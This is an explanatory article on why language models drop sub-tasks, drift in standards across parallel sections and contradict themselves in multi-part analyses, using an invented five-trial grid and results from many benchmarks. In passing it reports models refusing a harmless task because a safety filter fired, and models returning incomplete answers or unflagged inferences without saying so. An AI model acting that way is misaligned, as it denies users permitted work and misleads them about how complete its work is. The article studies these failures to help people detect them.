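# Reliability of language models on multi-part structured analysis: omitted sub-tasks, drift across parallel sections, and how to detect it

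## What a multi-part analysis asks of a model, and how it can fail

People often give a language model a long instruction with many parts, such as finding the same six terms in each of several contracts or answering the same questions about each of several studies. The answer is a multi-part structured analysis. Doctors who review the medical literature want this kind of analysis, as do lawyers, accountants and people who work with large spreadsheets.

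A multi-part analysis can contain a false figure, as any text can. It can also omit a part or judge the parts inconsistently, for example by reading the fourth study more leniently than the first. Someone who reads the text from top to bottom may notice neither problem. Current models get most of the individual parts right, but on some recent benchmarks (standard test sets) about half or more of their answers contain at least one failure.

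### Five studies, four questions

Suppose a reviewer gives a model five clinical trials of a blood-pressure drug and asks for four things about each: the sample size, the main effect, the risk of bias (how far the trial's design or conduct could have skewed its result) and the funding source. The instruction ends with a request to compare the five trials. The prompt is everything the reviewer supplies, so here it includes the papers as well as the instruction. The trials are invented. A careful human reader would fill in the grid like this:

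| | Sample size | Main effect (extra fall in blood pressure, mmHg) | Risk of bias | Funding source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 412 | 6.1 | Low | National research council |
| Study B | 180 | 8.4 | High: patients and doctors knew who received the drug | The drug's manufacturer |
| Study C | 96 | 3.0 | Some concerns: one patient in five dropped out | Not stated in the paper |
| Study D | 1,240 | 5.2 | Low | The manufacturer and a heart charity |
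| Study E | 305 | 7.0 | High: patients and doctors knew who received the drug | A hospital foundation |

The grid has twenty cells, each a sub-task that someone can check separately. The comparison is a further sub-task that depends on them. *EIFBENCH* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of very complex instructions, calls tasks parallel if they stand side by side and serial if they depend on earlier ones. Because the comparison is serial, a missing main effect for one trial also damages the comparison, which then covers only four trials without notice.

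### How the answer gets written

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, short chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. One token is about three-quarters of an English word, according to the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability of each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the model produces a marker that ends its turn or the answer reaches a length limit.

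The context window limits how much text the model can draw on at once, including the answer in progress, and a separate limit applies to the length of the answer. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's recent Claude models have a window of a million tokens and can write up to 128,000 tokens in one request. Five trial reports of 6,000 words each come to about 40,000 tokens, and a full answer to the grid might take 2,000. Lack of room therefore seldom explains a missing cell today, though Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

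A language model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. Researchers at Anthropic traced Claude's internal activity as it wrote verse and found possible rhymes there before it wrote the line leading to them. Reasoning models also generate hidden working before the visible answer, and they may list the requirements in it. But the basic procedure doesn't keep a tally of the twenty cells, so the model has to produce any tally itself.

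### Omission, drift, contradiction and unflagged inference

An *omission* is something that the prompt asks for or the source establishes, but the answer leaves out. If the section on Study D reports 1,240 patients, a fall of 5.2 and a low risk of bias but doesn't mention funding, the funding cell is missing. A smaller omission can occur within a cell that has been filled in. For example, "A heart charity funded Study D" leaves out the manufacturer, which is probably the funder the reviewer most wants to know about.

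Parallel sections are the parts of an answer that should apply the same questions and standards to different items. *Drift* is a change of standard, depth or wording between these sections that differences between the items do not justify. For example, patients and doctors knew who received the drug in both Study B and Study E, but the model rates B "high risk" for this and E "some concerns". Either rating might be defensible by itself, but a reader who sees both will conclude that E is the sounder trial, which nothing in the papers supports.

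A *contradiction* is a pair of statements in one answer that cannot both be true. For example, the section on Study A gives its sample size as 412, but the closing comparison calls Study D "the only trial with more than 400 patients". A reader can catch this without opening a paper if they still remember Study A's sample size when they reach the comparison. At least one of the statements in any contradiction is a commission error, meaning something in the answer that is wrong or that the source does not support.

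An *unflagged inference* is a conclusion that the model drew itself but wrote as if a source had stated it. For example, the report of Study C has no funding statement, and its authors work at a university. The model writes, "The authors' university funded Study C." This may well be true, but the reviewer now believes the paper says it and may cite the paper for it. An acceptable version would be "The paper names no funder; its authors work at a university."

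### Why nothing signals the failure

None of these failures raises an error. When a program calls Claude, the reply includes a field with the reason the model stopped, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the possible values. One value means that the response hit its length limit, so a program can detect an answer that was cut off. The most common value means only that the response ended naturally, and the document's advice for it is "Use the response." An answer that omits one of twenty cells can come back with the same value as a complete answer.

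The prose gives no more warning of an omission than the software does. A paragraph without a funding sentence is as grammatical as a paragraph with one, and every sentence in it may be true. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) gives the example of a user who asked for Spanish explorers who had sailed round the globe. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named Magellan and correctly noted that he was born in Portugal. A fact-checker would pass that answer, even though it misses the requirement that the explorers be Spanish. In another example, the user asked for a summary of an article without supplying it, and GPT-4o wrote one anyway. The equivalent in the grid would be a model confidently filling in five rows for Study C after the study failed to upload.

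Much stronger models still leave things out. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on professionals' questions about real-looking workbooks. One task was to list the codes in a clinical data dictionary that mark housebound patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave three of the eight codes, each with the right value, so looking up those three in the file would have revealed no error.

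Such a gap is easier to spot when the reader knows the right number beforehand. In a small test of older models reported in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025), GPT-4o gave five items where the prompt asked for eight, which a reader can catch by counting. Counting doesn't help someone who needs the housebound codes, because they don't know in advance that there are eight. The grid has both kinds of gap. The reviewer knows it should have twenty cells, but has to open the paper to learn that Study D had two funders.

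### Two ways to count

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, define two measures for a test of *m* prompts with *n* instructions in each. Let *s<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if answer *i* fulfils instruction *j*, and 0 if it does not. Item-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions that the answers fulfil:

$$\text{item-level accuracy} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

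All-parts accuracy, which papers usually call prompt-level accuracy, is the share of answers that fulfil every instruction:

$$\text{all-parts accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

The product is 1 only when every factor is 1, so a single missing cell gives the whole answer a score of 0. If four answers to the twenty-cell grid are correct except for one missing cell in the first and three in the second, item-level accuracy is 76/80, or 95%, but all-parts accuracy is 2/4, or 50%.

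If each of the 20 cells has the same chance *p* of success, independent of the others, the chance of a complete answer is *p*<sup>20</sup> and the average number of failed cells is 20(1 − *p*).

| Success rate per cell | Answers with all twenty cells | Failed cells per answer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 98% | 67% | 0.4 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 90% | 12% | 2 |

If a model got 98% of cells right, a third of its grids would be incomplete. For 95% of grids to be complete, it would have to get about 99.7% of cells right.

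Measured results show the same gap. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested models on 615 questions from business-school cases, each with a checklist drawn from the instructor's solution. Claude Fable 5 satisfied 88.0% of the checklist on average, but satisfied the whole checklist on only 50.9% of questions. The researchers caution that requiring a perfect score can be unreasonable for an open-ended question. That caution applies less to a grid of facts, where the reviewer asked for and needs every cell. On GDP.xlsx, the best configuration, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion in only 38.3% of attempts. That figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because the professionals who wrote the tasks started from work that models had already failed at.

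The independence assumption is also rough for the business-case results. With an average of about 13.6 criteria per checklist and 88% of criteria met, independent misses would leave roughly 18% of answers complete. The observed share is nearly three times that. Some of the excess comes from uneven checklist lengths, since short lists are easier to complete. The rest is probably because misses cluster on hard questions, leaving more of the other answers complete.

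The share of complete grids can depend heavily on how failures cluster. In a hundred grids of 20 cells each, 98% accuracy per cell leaves 40 failures. If each failure falls in a different grid, 60% of the grids are complete, but if the failures fill two grids, 98% are complete. The 67% figure, which assumes independent failures, is near the low end of that range. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which studies a five-step tax task, treats the product of the per-step accuracies as "a reference point, not an assumption", because true accuracy is higher when errors cluster on the same hard cases and lower when they scatter.

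If the per-cell success rate *p* is held fixed, clustered errors push all-parts accuracy above *p<sup>n</sup>*. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) claims the opposite, on the grounds that one misread requirement early in an answer spoils everything that depends on it. Such cascades can lower *p* itself, in which case a rate measured on one question at a time will be too high for a grid of twenty. Harada and colleagues found a gap of this kind with ten instructions. Multiplying the success rates of instructions given alone missed the true all-parts accuracy by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.02 for rates measured with all ten given together. The *p* used with the table above should therefore come from complete grids.

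An answer with a full score on either measure can also have faults that the measure doesn't check. The graders in the business-case study checked each criterion but did not look for unsupported statements outside the checklist. An answer could pass even if it included an inference without flagging it as one, or rated two trials by different standards.

### What counts as a missing part

Both formulas depend on someone deciding when a cell is fulfilled, and a zero alone doesn't show whether the cell was dropped or done badly. A dropped cell is empty, and the remedy is to ask the model again. If a cell is wrong or partial, the reviewer has to notice the error first, as when the model gives Study A's sample size as 590 because it took the number of patients screened.

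Published work on extracting data from medical studies, the closest match to the grid, differs on whether missing or incorrect values are more common. In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, missing fields made up 87.8% of all errors and incorrect values 10.3%. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research), by contrast, an average of 72.9% of entries were accurate, 13.4% incorrect, 5.3% incomplete and 7.9% missing, and no study was extracted without a fault. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, which used the newer GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3, attributes most problems to partly correct entries, such as a measure without its range.

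Differences between the models and papers could explain much of this. The size of a cell also affects whether a gap counts as an omission. A missing range is an omission if the range has its own cell, but only a flaw if it belongs inside a larger "main effect" cell. Zou and colleagues deal with this by scoring at two levels. They grade each constraint (a requirement on how to do a task) separately, and they credit an instruction only when the answer meets all of its constraints.

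Merged cells are harder to classify. For example, the sentence "Studies B and E, which enrolled 485 patients between them, had the largest effects" mentions both trials and touches on two of the four questions. A keyword search would pass it, but the reviewer cannot recover either trial's sample size or effect from it, so all four cells are effectively missing.

Finally, some cells should have no value. No paper in the reviewer's pile states who funded Study C, and a conditional instruction ("give the dropout rate if it exceeds 10%") leaves some cells empty by design. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) scores answers to three-part questions whose reference material covers only some of the parts. Making no claim about an uncovered part counts as correct, even if the answer doesn't mention the gap, and withholding a covered part counts as a fault. Accepting silence seems too generous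 for the grid, because a blank funding cell for Study C looks the same as one left blank by mistake for Study D, where the paper names two funders. The reviewer therefore needs the words "not stated in the paper", and still has to check that they are true. On another GDP.xlsx task, GPT-6 Astra stated that the workbook did not identify who handled a pending certification, but the information was on another tab.

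## Why models drop sub-tasks

A language model can leave out a sub-task that it would have done correctly if it were the only request. Researchers have mostly investigated three possible causes, which are the number of instructions, competition from other demanding work in the same prompt, and the length of the answer. Their effects are hard to separate because a prompt with more instructions usually involves more work and produces a longer answer.

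The number of sub-tasks alone is now the weakest explanation for a gap in a task as small as the twenty-cell grid. In a May 2026 test, leading models included all 500 required words in a single report. Models of the same generation still often failed to follow a rule that applied to only one section of the answer.

### The number of instructions

The best-known test of how many instructions a model can follow at once is IFScale, which Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*. The model must write a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500 words, such as "customer" and "revenue", and a program searches the report for exact matches. The researchers tested 20 leading models of the time. With 500 words on the list, the best model included 68% of them and omitted about 160.

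Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, summarises how accuracy fell as the number of words rose to 500. OpenAI's o3 was almost flawless up to a certain number of words, then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 lost accuracy at a steady rate, while GPT-4o declined exponentially, with the steepest losses early on. Vasileva, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, also describes phase transitions, which are abrupt changes as constraints accumulate. Someone who tested a prompt only on a small job would not have seen o3's later drop.

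When the list was long, most errors were omissions, and their position depended on the list's length. In short lists, models omitted words from the last third about as often as words from the first third. At 150 to 200 words, they omitted late words noticeably more often than early ones. Near 500 words, the errors were spread evenly again, so a bias towards early items is a sign of moderate overload and can disappear when the overload gets worse.

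IFScale doesn't isolate the effect of the number of instructions, because a report that must contain 500 arbitrary words is also harder to write. Harada and colleagues controlled for this in their benchmark ManyIFEval by adding between one and ten instructions to each of the same 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. The instructions were compatible with one another and simple enough for a program to check. All-parts accuracy fell consistently as instructions were added, across ten models from 2024 and early 2025.

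The share of answers that meet every instruction falls faster than the number of instructions alone would explain. In one set of answers, 57.4% met all five instructions and 21.3% met all ten. If each instruction had kept the same independent chance of being met, about 33% would have met all ten (57.4% squared). Still assuming independence, the success rate per instruction fell from about 90% to 86%. Each added instruction therefore made the others slightly less likely to be met.

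A model can still complete the main task when it breaks some of the side rules. Harada and colleagues also asked models to write short Python programs under up to six style rules. As the number of rules grew, the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable, but the share that followed every rule fell. Similarly, a reviewer's grid could have every main effect correct but some funding sources missing.

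Kutomanov tried to isolate the effect of the number of instructions by removing the writing task. Each rule required GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so every replacement was either right or wrong. Over 642,430 replacements, the model could follow about 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy. When the text was as dense as possible with words to replace, that number halved to 18 or 19. Even in this test, the limit depended on how many replacements the rules required, so the model had no fixed capacity for instructions.

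All of these limits come from older models. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a rerun of IFScale in May 2026. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems and ran the test itself, but it released the code and data. Three models from the original study got roughly the same results as before. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list into the thousands until they failed.

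DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Beyond that, it sometimes stopped partway through a report, politely noting that the full report was impractical. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused the task, apparently because some combinations of harmless words set off a safety filter. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning and produced little or no report. These thresholds are rough because Arize made only 56 calls to DeepSeek's model and 92 to GPT-5.5, including trial runs, but the improvement at 500 words is too large for the small number of calls to cast doubt on it.

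### Why including a word is a weak test

Arize treats the word list as a proxy for instructions in general, but cautions that it is evidence about named items, not proof about every kind of instruction. The caution seems well placed. A model told to include the word "revenue" only has to copy it somewhere. To give Study D's funding source, the model has to find the funding statement in the paper, identify both funders it lists and put them in the right section.

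The scoring is also much more lenient than a reviewer would be. A required word can appear anywhere in the report, several can share a sentence, and the program doesn't check whether the sentence makes sense. An answer that used the word "funding" in all five sections without naming a funder would get full marks.

IFScale shows that a current model that misses one cell in twenty has not simply exceeded the number of listed items it can handle. Models can also omit items when given few instructions. GPT-6 Astra missed five of the eight codes for housebound patients when asked for a single list.

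### Instructions that get in each other's way

Required words rarely interfere with one another, but other instructions do. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) combined up to twenty instructions about format, length, wording and content, drawn at random from a pool of 22. With one instruction, the three models they tested complied about 96% of the time. With twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 60% of the instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

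In one example, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions, including one to answer in JSON, a rigid data format that programs can read. It answered in JSON and, as a result, failed four of the other instructions. JSON has no place for a Markdown heading or a separate summary line, and the model's keys contained capital letters although another instruction required lower case. The output contained no warning that any instructions had been missed.

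The twenty-instruction figures make the models look worse than they are, because some of the instructions conflict. Anand and Chattaraj did not screen out impossible combinations, reasoning that nobody screens real prompts either. Of the 231 possible pairs in the pool of 22 instructions, 15 are logically impossible to satisfy together, and a draw of twenty instructions contains about twelve of those pairs on average. But nine of the 15 involve the JSON rule, so a model could avoid those conflicts by breaking that rule alone. Conflicting instructions therefore can't explain the whole fall to 20%.

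Models also failed some pairs of requirements that they could have satisfied together. For example, no answer had both exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions". In the paper, such pairs make up about 12% of the possible ones, but the confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6% and so excludes that estimate, which makes the exact share doubtful.

A reviewer can easily write conflicting instructions into the grid. For a trial with several flaws, a model may not be able to follow both "Keep each study under 50 words" and "explain every risk-of-bias rating." If it keeps to the word limit and drops an explanation, the reviewer sees an omission that the prompt caused.

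### Competition between demanding sub-tasks

Much of the evidence on competition between sub-tasks comes from mathematics, where researchers can give a model the same problem alone and alongside others. In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) joined several consecutive questions from each of seven existing benchmarks into one prompt and told the model to answer them one by one. Each question appeared once in every position, so a difficult question could not distort the results by always coming last. They scored the share of individual questions answered correctly, so the falls in accuracy they found are not just a result of longer prompts having more questions to get wrong.

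The effect of grouping problems together depended heavily on their difficulty. DeepSeek-R1, a leading reasoning model of early 2025, solved 96.20% of a set of school arithmetic problems when given one at a time and 96.16% when given three to twelve together. On problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, its accuracy fell from 81.66% one at a time to 52.49% in groups of two to five.

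Pan and colleagues sorted the errors into six types:

- the answer hit its length limit
- the model repeated itself endlessly
- the answer broke the required format
- the model skipped a question in its reasoning
- the model worked out an answer but left it out of the final summary
- the reasoning itself was wrong

Skipped questions and faulty reasoning were DeepSeek-R1's dominant types of error, together accounting for 42% of its loss on the AIME problems. The model often concentrated on the first question even though the prompt told it to answer each in turn. Raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference, so lack of room was not the main cause.

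One proposed explanation is overthinking. A model that reasons at length about the first question has less room for the rest, and the extra text may interfere with its later work. Models that handled several questions well used fewer tokens on the first one. Accuracy was also lower on questions later in the prompt. Stronger support comes from models trained to reason more briefly. On single problems from another mathematics benchmark, one such model scored 88.2% and a comparable DeepSeek model scored 93.0%. With nine problems in the prompt, the briefer model scored 66.0% and the DeepSeek model 49.4%. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shorter reasoning, but the reversal is hard to explain by ability alone.

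Much stronger models have replaced all of these, so the 29-point drop is weak evidence of the size of the effect today. Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour in Arize's test looks like a 2026 case of the same effect, because reasoning used up the space that the report needed, though this happened only when the task required thousands of words. In the grid, overthinking would probably appear as a careful risk-of-bias assessment for Study A and a hurried one for Study E, with an empty cell only in the worst case.

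### Formatting duties under load

Models have to carry out some sub-tasks, such as ending the answer with a fixed phrase, while doing something else. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, compares this with prospective memory, the psychologists' term for remembering to do something later. Mittal started with 90 prompts, each combining a writing task with a formatting rule. Three models followed the rule in 86% to 89% of cases. Mittal then added a second task to the same prompts, such as a trivia question, arithmetic problems or an article to summarise.

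Compliance fell in every combination of model and added task. Adding one trivia question lowered it by 1 to 6 points, and adding five arithmetic problems lowered it by 17 to 20. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of an answer. Adding a single arithmetic problem lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 points. Compliance with prohibitions such as "use no commas" or "avoid these words" hardly fell. Mittal suggests that this is because a prohibition applies at every word, whereas a closing phrase has to appear at one point, hundreds of tokens after the model starts writing. The study used only six prompts for each type of rule, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

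In many of these failures, the model may not have forgotten anything. One prompt asked for a rap song that ended with "Peace!" and no words after it, followed by a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. The checker marked this as a failure because "Peace!" did not end the whole response, but a reader might well say that the model had done what the user wanted.

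Mittal inspected 187 cases in which a model did an added task correctly but broke a rule it had followed without that task. In 169 of them, by Mittal's own categories, the model followed the rule in one part of the answer and broke it in another. This seems to be at least partly due to uncertainty about which parts of the answer the rule covered.

Formatting rules also lowered accuracy on the added tasks. The paper's most striking drop, from 93% to 27% for o4-mini, compares one arithmetic problem without a formatting rule to three problems with a rule. With one problem in both conditions, adding the rule lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9%. Accuracy with five problems was 53.7%, twice as high as with three, which would be unexpected if the cause were simply overload.

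Mittal hypothesizes that a rule still in the context window has less influence on the next token as the model's internal state fills up with information about the current task. The experiments measured only the output, so they can't confirm this.

### The length of the answer

Length could cause omissions in two ways. An instruction may lose influence as the response gets longer, or the model may tend towards answers of a certain length and compress or skip material to stay near that length.

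LongGenBench, an earlier benchmark that Kutomanov summarises, provides evidence on the loss of influence. It required models to write 16,000 or 32,000 tokens and include particular things at particular places. Departures from the instructions became noticeable after about 4,000 tokens and then increased. Qwen2-72B, a model from 2024, met 24.0% of the requirements tied to a place in a 16,000-token answer. It wrote 94.3% of the prescribed parts at that length but only 66.2% at 32,000 tokens. About 45% of the long answers degenerated into repetition. These figures are historical, and a full answer to the twenty-cell grid takes only around 2,000 tokens, but the same four questions about fifty studies would take about 20,000.

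In one legal project, a model seemed to omit sub-tasks because it tended towards a certain output length. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used DeepSeek V3 to process about 330,000 Italian tax judgments. For each legal issue a court had decided, the model had to record the facts, the law cited, the judge's reasoning and the outcome. A single prompt worked for short judgments, but on long ones with several issues, the researchers noticed that the answers became too concise and left out issues. They concluded that the model had a "preferred" output length, and divided the work on long judgments into separate steps.

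If a model tends to keep its answers near 2,000 tokens, it has 100 tokens for each of 20 cells but only ten for each of 200. With 200 cells, it would have to shorten every cell drastically or leave some out. The researchers saw both during development but didn't measure either. They also expected that a more powerful model could manage with a single prompt.

The project measured omissions in the finished system by having two tax lawyers each read 35 judgments. The model had found 69.9% of one lawyer's issues and 82.3% of the other's, and the lawyers considered only about 6% of the issues it reported to be absent. These figures are inconclusive because the prompt asked for the "main" issues, "typically one or two", whereas the lawyers found about two per judgment on average. The researchers chose that wording because they preferred a missed issue to an invented one. A reviewer who asks for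 each trial's "main funder" makes the same trade-off, perhaps unintentionally, and may miss the manufacturer in Study D.

Much larger batches contain both more items and more text. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados gave models many items at once for tasks they do well one item at a time, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Performance slipped slightly at 20 to 100 items and collapsed on larger sets. A reviewer with five papers is well below the 20-to-100 range, but one with 300 abstracts is beyond it. A single overall answer, such as the share of positive trials, would not reveal which abstracts the model had skipped.

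### Rules that apply to one section

Many of the failures Mittal inspected involved which parts of the answer a rule applied to. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tests this directly with 600 prompts whose rules apply to the whole answer, a section, or a part within a section. In one example, a financial report's executive summary must contain a subsection called "Highlights", written as a single sentence that mentions "YoY" (year on year). The checking program has to find that subsection before it looks for "YoY", whereas a simpler checker would accept the term anywhere in the report.

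Such prompts are common in practice. Mao and Chen examined 606 prompts that specify a structured format, taken from published software, and 68% had at least one rule nested inside another. The table gives all-parts accuracy for the two best of the seven models they tested.

| Where the rules apply | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer only | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| One level of nesting | 49.3% | 42.0% |
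| Two levels | 43.3% | 28.0% |
| Three levels | 35.3% | 22.7% |

The largest drop comes with the first level of nesting, and the grid has at least one level. For example, the instruction "Rate the risk of bias as low, some concerns or high" applies to one cell in each of five sections. Rules like this one, which restrict a value to a fixed set of options, were also among the harder types, and GPT-5.5 followed them 82% of the time.

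The figures probably overstate how much content a human reader would miss. A person might easily find a section under a slightly different heading, but software that depends on the exact heading would not. When the program can't find a section, it marks every rule inside it as failed. GPT-5.5 met 65% of the individual rules overall, but 82% to 98% on the five rule types that the seven models together found hardest. This suggests that it lost many points on sections the program couldn't find. Deeper nesting also tends to bring more rules, and the benchmark doesn't hold the number of rules constant.

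A model can list the requirements in its reasoning and still miss some of them in its answer. Mao and Chen read the models' reasoning on the most deeply nested prompts and found that Claude Opus 4.6 almost always began by restating the rules as a numbered list, yet only 22.7% of its answers satisfied all of them. GPT-5.5 worked through the rules topic by topic and did better. Mao and Chen attribute both models' lead over the other five to explicit reasoning, but they didn't run either model without it.

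### Omissions that the model mentions

Sometimes the answer contains evidence that the model had not lost the requirement. Hao and colleagues read faulty answers to factual questions with several conditions and found that models often included a caveat that an answer might not fully satisfy the question, then gave it anyway. This tended to happen when the wrong answer was someone famous. GPT-4o's answer about the Portuguese-born Magellan fits the pattern.

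Hao and colleagues describe this under the heading "LLMs know when they are omitting", which goes further than their evidence. They read selected answers from 2024 models and did not count how often it happened. But the examples do show that a model can write about a condition and still fail to act on it, so an omission need not come from forgetting. More recently, in Arize's test, GPT-5.5 produced unfinished reports with a note acknowledging that they were incomplete. For the reviewer, a half-sentence such as "although the trial also had industry support" may be the only sign that the funding cell is incomplete.

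They report that the share of fully correct answers consistently declines when a question has more than four conditions, but their counts show a less clear pattern. GPT-4o's share fell from 70% to 43% on history questions but rose from 42% to 53% on technology questions. The topic and the particular conditions evidently mattered as well as the number of conditions.

### What changing the prompt achieves

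If an instruction loses influence during a long or demanding answer, repeating it at the end of the prompt should help. Mittal's results seem to support this. With the rule under a heading in capitals and a reminder as the last sentence, compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, often higher than without any added task. The improvement can't all be due to the reminder, because those prompts also dropped the original writing task. The model then had one job instead of two, and it was clearer which part of the answer the rule covered.

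A separate experiment by Mittal gives a fairer comparison, because only the reminder changed. The prompts combined up to five formatting rules with up to three arithmetic problems. On average, the reminder raised all-parts accuracy by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama 3.3 and 1.7 for DeepSeek. The effect varied widely between combinations, and in one, DeepSeek's accuracy was 70% without the reminder and 40% with it. Each combination had only ten prompts, so some of that variation is due to chance. One general reminder about "all instructions" seems to help little when a prompt contains several.

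Repeating instructions helps more when they are far apart. In MMMT-IF, a benchmark that Kutomanov summarises, the user adds requirements over a conversation of up to 20 turns. Repeating them all at the end raised the share that models met by 22.3 points on average. Part of the difficulty was finding the requirements. Four questions in one paragraph are easy to find, but they may be harder to find when 40,000 tokens of trial reports follow them.

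Anand and Chattaraj tried a more thorough remedy, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote all the instructions as a numbered checklist that merged overlapping rules, stated which rule takes priority in a conflict, and ended by telling the model to verify every item. With eight to twenty instructions, the checklist raised the share that GPT-5-mini followed by 11.0 percentage points and the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed by 3.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no reliable change.

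In a smaller test on nine models, those that followed more of the original instructions also generally gained less from the rewrite. The largest models from OpenAI and Google gained less than their smaller ones, and Anthropic's two larger models did slightly worse with the rewritten prompt. The researchers had predicted that rewriting would recover at least half of the loss, but it did not do so for any model. Even with the rewritten prompt, GPT-5-mini failed about two-thirds of the instructions when given twenty. A checklist takes little effort to write and may help a small model, but a reviewer using a leading model has little reason to expect much from it.

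The order of the sub-tasks can also matter, but the evidence conflicts on which order is best. Pan and colleagues found that models did better on mathematics problems when the easy ones came first, probably because a hard opening problem set off long reasoning. In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, cited by Kutomanov, models did better when the hardest constraints within a single instruction came first. The grid resembles both tasks, since each risk-of-bias rating is a small problem to solve and the sample size is a simple requirement to meet. A reviewer would therefore have to test both orders with the model in use.

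## How standards and statements change from one section to the next

An answer can fill all twenty cells and still mislead if the standard changes between cells or the cells contradict one another. A contradiction is easy to see once the two statements are side by side. Drift in the standard is harder to detect because the reader has to compare the reasons for the ratings as well as the ratings themselves.

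Researchers have mostly studied changing standards by altering an item's context, such as earlier verdicts or other items in the prompt, and checking whether the model's verdict on that item changes. It often does. In the worst case below, putting twenty studies in each prompt instead of one changed more than a quarter of a model's decisions. None of these experiments compared parallel sections within a single answer, so drift in the grid is plausible, but they don't show how common it is.

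### Judging an item after other verdicts

In *AMEL* ("accumulated message effect on LLM judgments"), Temkit (2026) tested whether earlier verdicts in a conversation change the next one. Models answered yes or no to whether a piece of code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was a healthy choice.

The model first judged the item alone ten times, which gave a baseline share of "yes" and "no" answers. It then judged the same item ten times at the end of a conversation containing 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers about other items. Depending on the conversation, the earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or balanced. Temkit assembled these answers from clear-cut items with correct verdicts rather than having the model produce them. The experiment covered 63 test items and 12 models and took 84,088 calls.

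The majority verdict changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and conversation. It changed in 29% of combinations for code but only 6% for meals, perhaps because "ready for use" is a vaguer standard than "healthy". Chance probably explains little of this, because in most cases the model gave the same answer every time it judged the item alone.

Temkit's headline result is an average shift of about five percentage points. Temkit describes it as a move towards "no", and towards whichever verdict dominated the conversation. The formula in the paper implies something else:

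$$\text{shift} = P(\text{target answer after the conversation}) - P(\text{target answer alone})$$

The target answer is "no" after mostly negative or balanced conversations and "yes" after mostly positive ones. So a negative shift after a mostly negative conversation means the model said "no" less often than before.

| Earlier answers | Target answer | Average shift (points) | Change in "yes" answers (points) |
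|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | "No" | −11.3 | +11.3 |
| Half and half | "No" | −10.1 | +10.1 |
| 90% "yes" | "Yes" | +5.3 | +5.3 |

The headline figure of five points is the average of the third column, which mixes two opposite scales. On a single scale, earlier verdicts of any kind made "yes" more common, by about nine points on average. The increase was largest when the earlier verdicts were mostly negative.

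Other results in the paper support this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, rejected each of five borderline comments all ten times when it saw them alone. One of them was "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" After ten mostly negative turns, the model approved all five every time. In a separate test on code, Temkit recorded the probability the model gave to "yes" as its first word. That probability started at 0.13 and rose after both negative and positive conversations.

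Contrast may be part of the explanation. After a run of code with glaring security holes, a merely untidy program may look acceptable. That would explain why the largest shift followed the most rejections, but not the smaller rise in "yes" answers after mostly positive conversations.

Individual items also moved more than the averages suggest, some up and some down. The share of target answers for an item changed by an average of 17 points, regardless of direction, after mostly negative conversations and by 11 after mostly positive ones. Another weakness is that Temkit's software couldn't classify 7% of the replies as "yes" or "no". If all of those replies had gone against the effect, the average shift would have almost disappeared.

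The shift was larger on items the model was unsure about, the borderline cases where a reviewer most needs a steady standard. On Temkit's mixed scale, it averaged 13.5 points for items on which the model's baseline answers were most evenly split, and 4.1 points for items on which they were all the same. When standardised for how much the results varied, the effect was a little over twice as large on the uncertain items.

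Fifty earlier verdicts had about the same effect as five. Temkit didn't test fewer than five, so the shift may begin with the first. The result didn't fully hold for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. In the probability test, its probability of "yes" was 4 points higher after 50 mostly negative turns than after 5, and 13 points higher when the turns were mostly positive.

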